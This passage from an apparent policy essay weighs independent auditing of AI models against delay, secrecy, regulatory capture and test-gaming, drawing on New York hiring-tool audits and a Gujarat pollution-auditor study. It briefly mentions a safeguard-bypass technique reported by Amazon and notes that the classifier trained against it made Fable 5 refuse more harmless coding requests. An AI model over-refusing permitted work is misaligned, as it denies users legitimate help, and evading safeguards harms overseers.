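The city's enforcement relied largely on complaints, but candidates rarely know that software has rejected them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had the power to act, but judged the companies compliant partly because it had not looked closely enough.

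The two studies show that the audit system misses much of the market, but not whether the hiring tools are biased, because neither study tested the tools. To find out whether audit results reflect how the tools behave, researchers would have to compare those results with their own measurements of the same tools.

Economists have done this for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that these auditors put 7 per cent of plants above the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements put 59 per cent above it. The researchers then assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants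 reduced their pollution. The conflict of interest is the same when an AI developer picks and pays its auditor, as the accord allows, although an AI model is harder to measure than a plant's emissions.

### The costs of looking harder

More access for independent testers would address several of the failures described here. The DMV would have seen the dragging sooner, and New York's inspectors would have found more missing audits. But access takes time, and delay can harm users as well as developers. For 19 days, the order against Fable 5 kept the model from its users, including people who used it to find and fix security flaws. A review can also delay a safer model. Mythos 5.1 behaved far better than Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulations, so delaying it by a month would have left some users with the worse model. A regulator could reduce this harm by allowing improved replacements to be released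 quickly and testing them further afterward.

Secrecy is harder to settle because some of it makes tests better. If the NSA published its hacking test, developers could train models on it and criminals could learn from it. But outsiders cannot find mistakes in a test they have never seen, and a company cannot challenge a result it never receives. Tech Policy Press sensibly proposes letting technical details stay classified while requiring the government to state which capabilities trigger coverage, what standard of evidence applies and how the NSA's director decides. The Commerce Department could have followed this approach in June without publishing the bypass.

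Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can begin with useful help. The staff and computing power that Anthropic has promised would let government researchers run tests they could not otherwise afford, but would also make them dependent on a company they have to judge. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test models before release. Such a body would have expertise that many governments lack, but its members would share an interest in tests that their models can pass. A levy on all developers, paid into a fund they do not control, would provide money with fewer conditions, much as the central fund did in Gujarat.

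The James Madison Institute warns that a government able to hold back a company's models could extract concessions from it, including over what the models may say. This objection is strongest against a secret process with no appeal. It is weaker against independent testers who publish their findings but cannot block a release, even of a dangerous model.

Finally, any fixed test rewards developers for passing it. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier against the technique that had alarmed the government. The new figure of 99 per cent applies only to that technique, so it can't be used to estimate how many others would work. The change also made Fable 5 block more harmless coding requests. Regulators can limit this incentive by keeping some tests unpublished, replacing them often and following up with records from real use. Results from different years would then be harder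 to compare, and a developer might fail a test it had no chance to prepare for.
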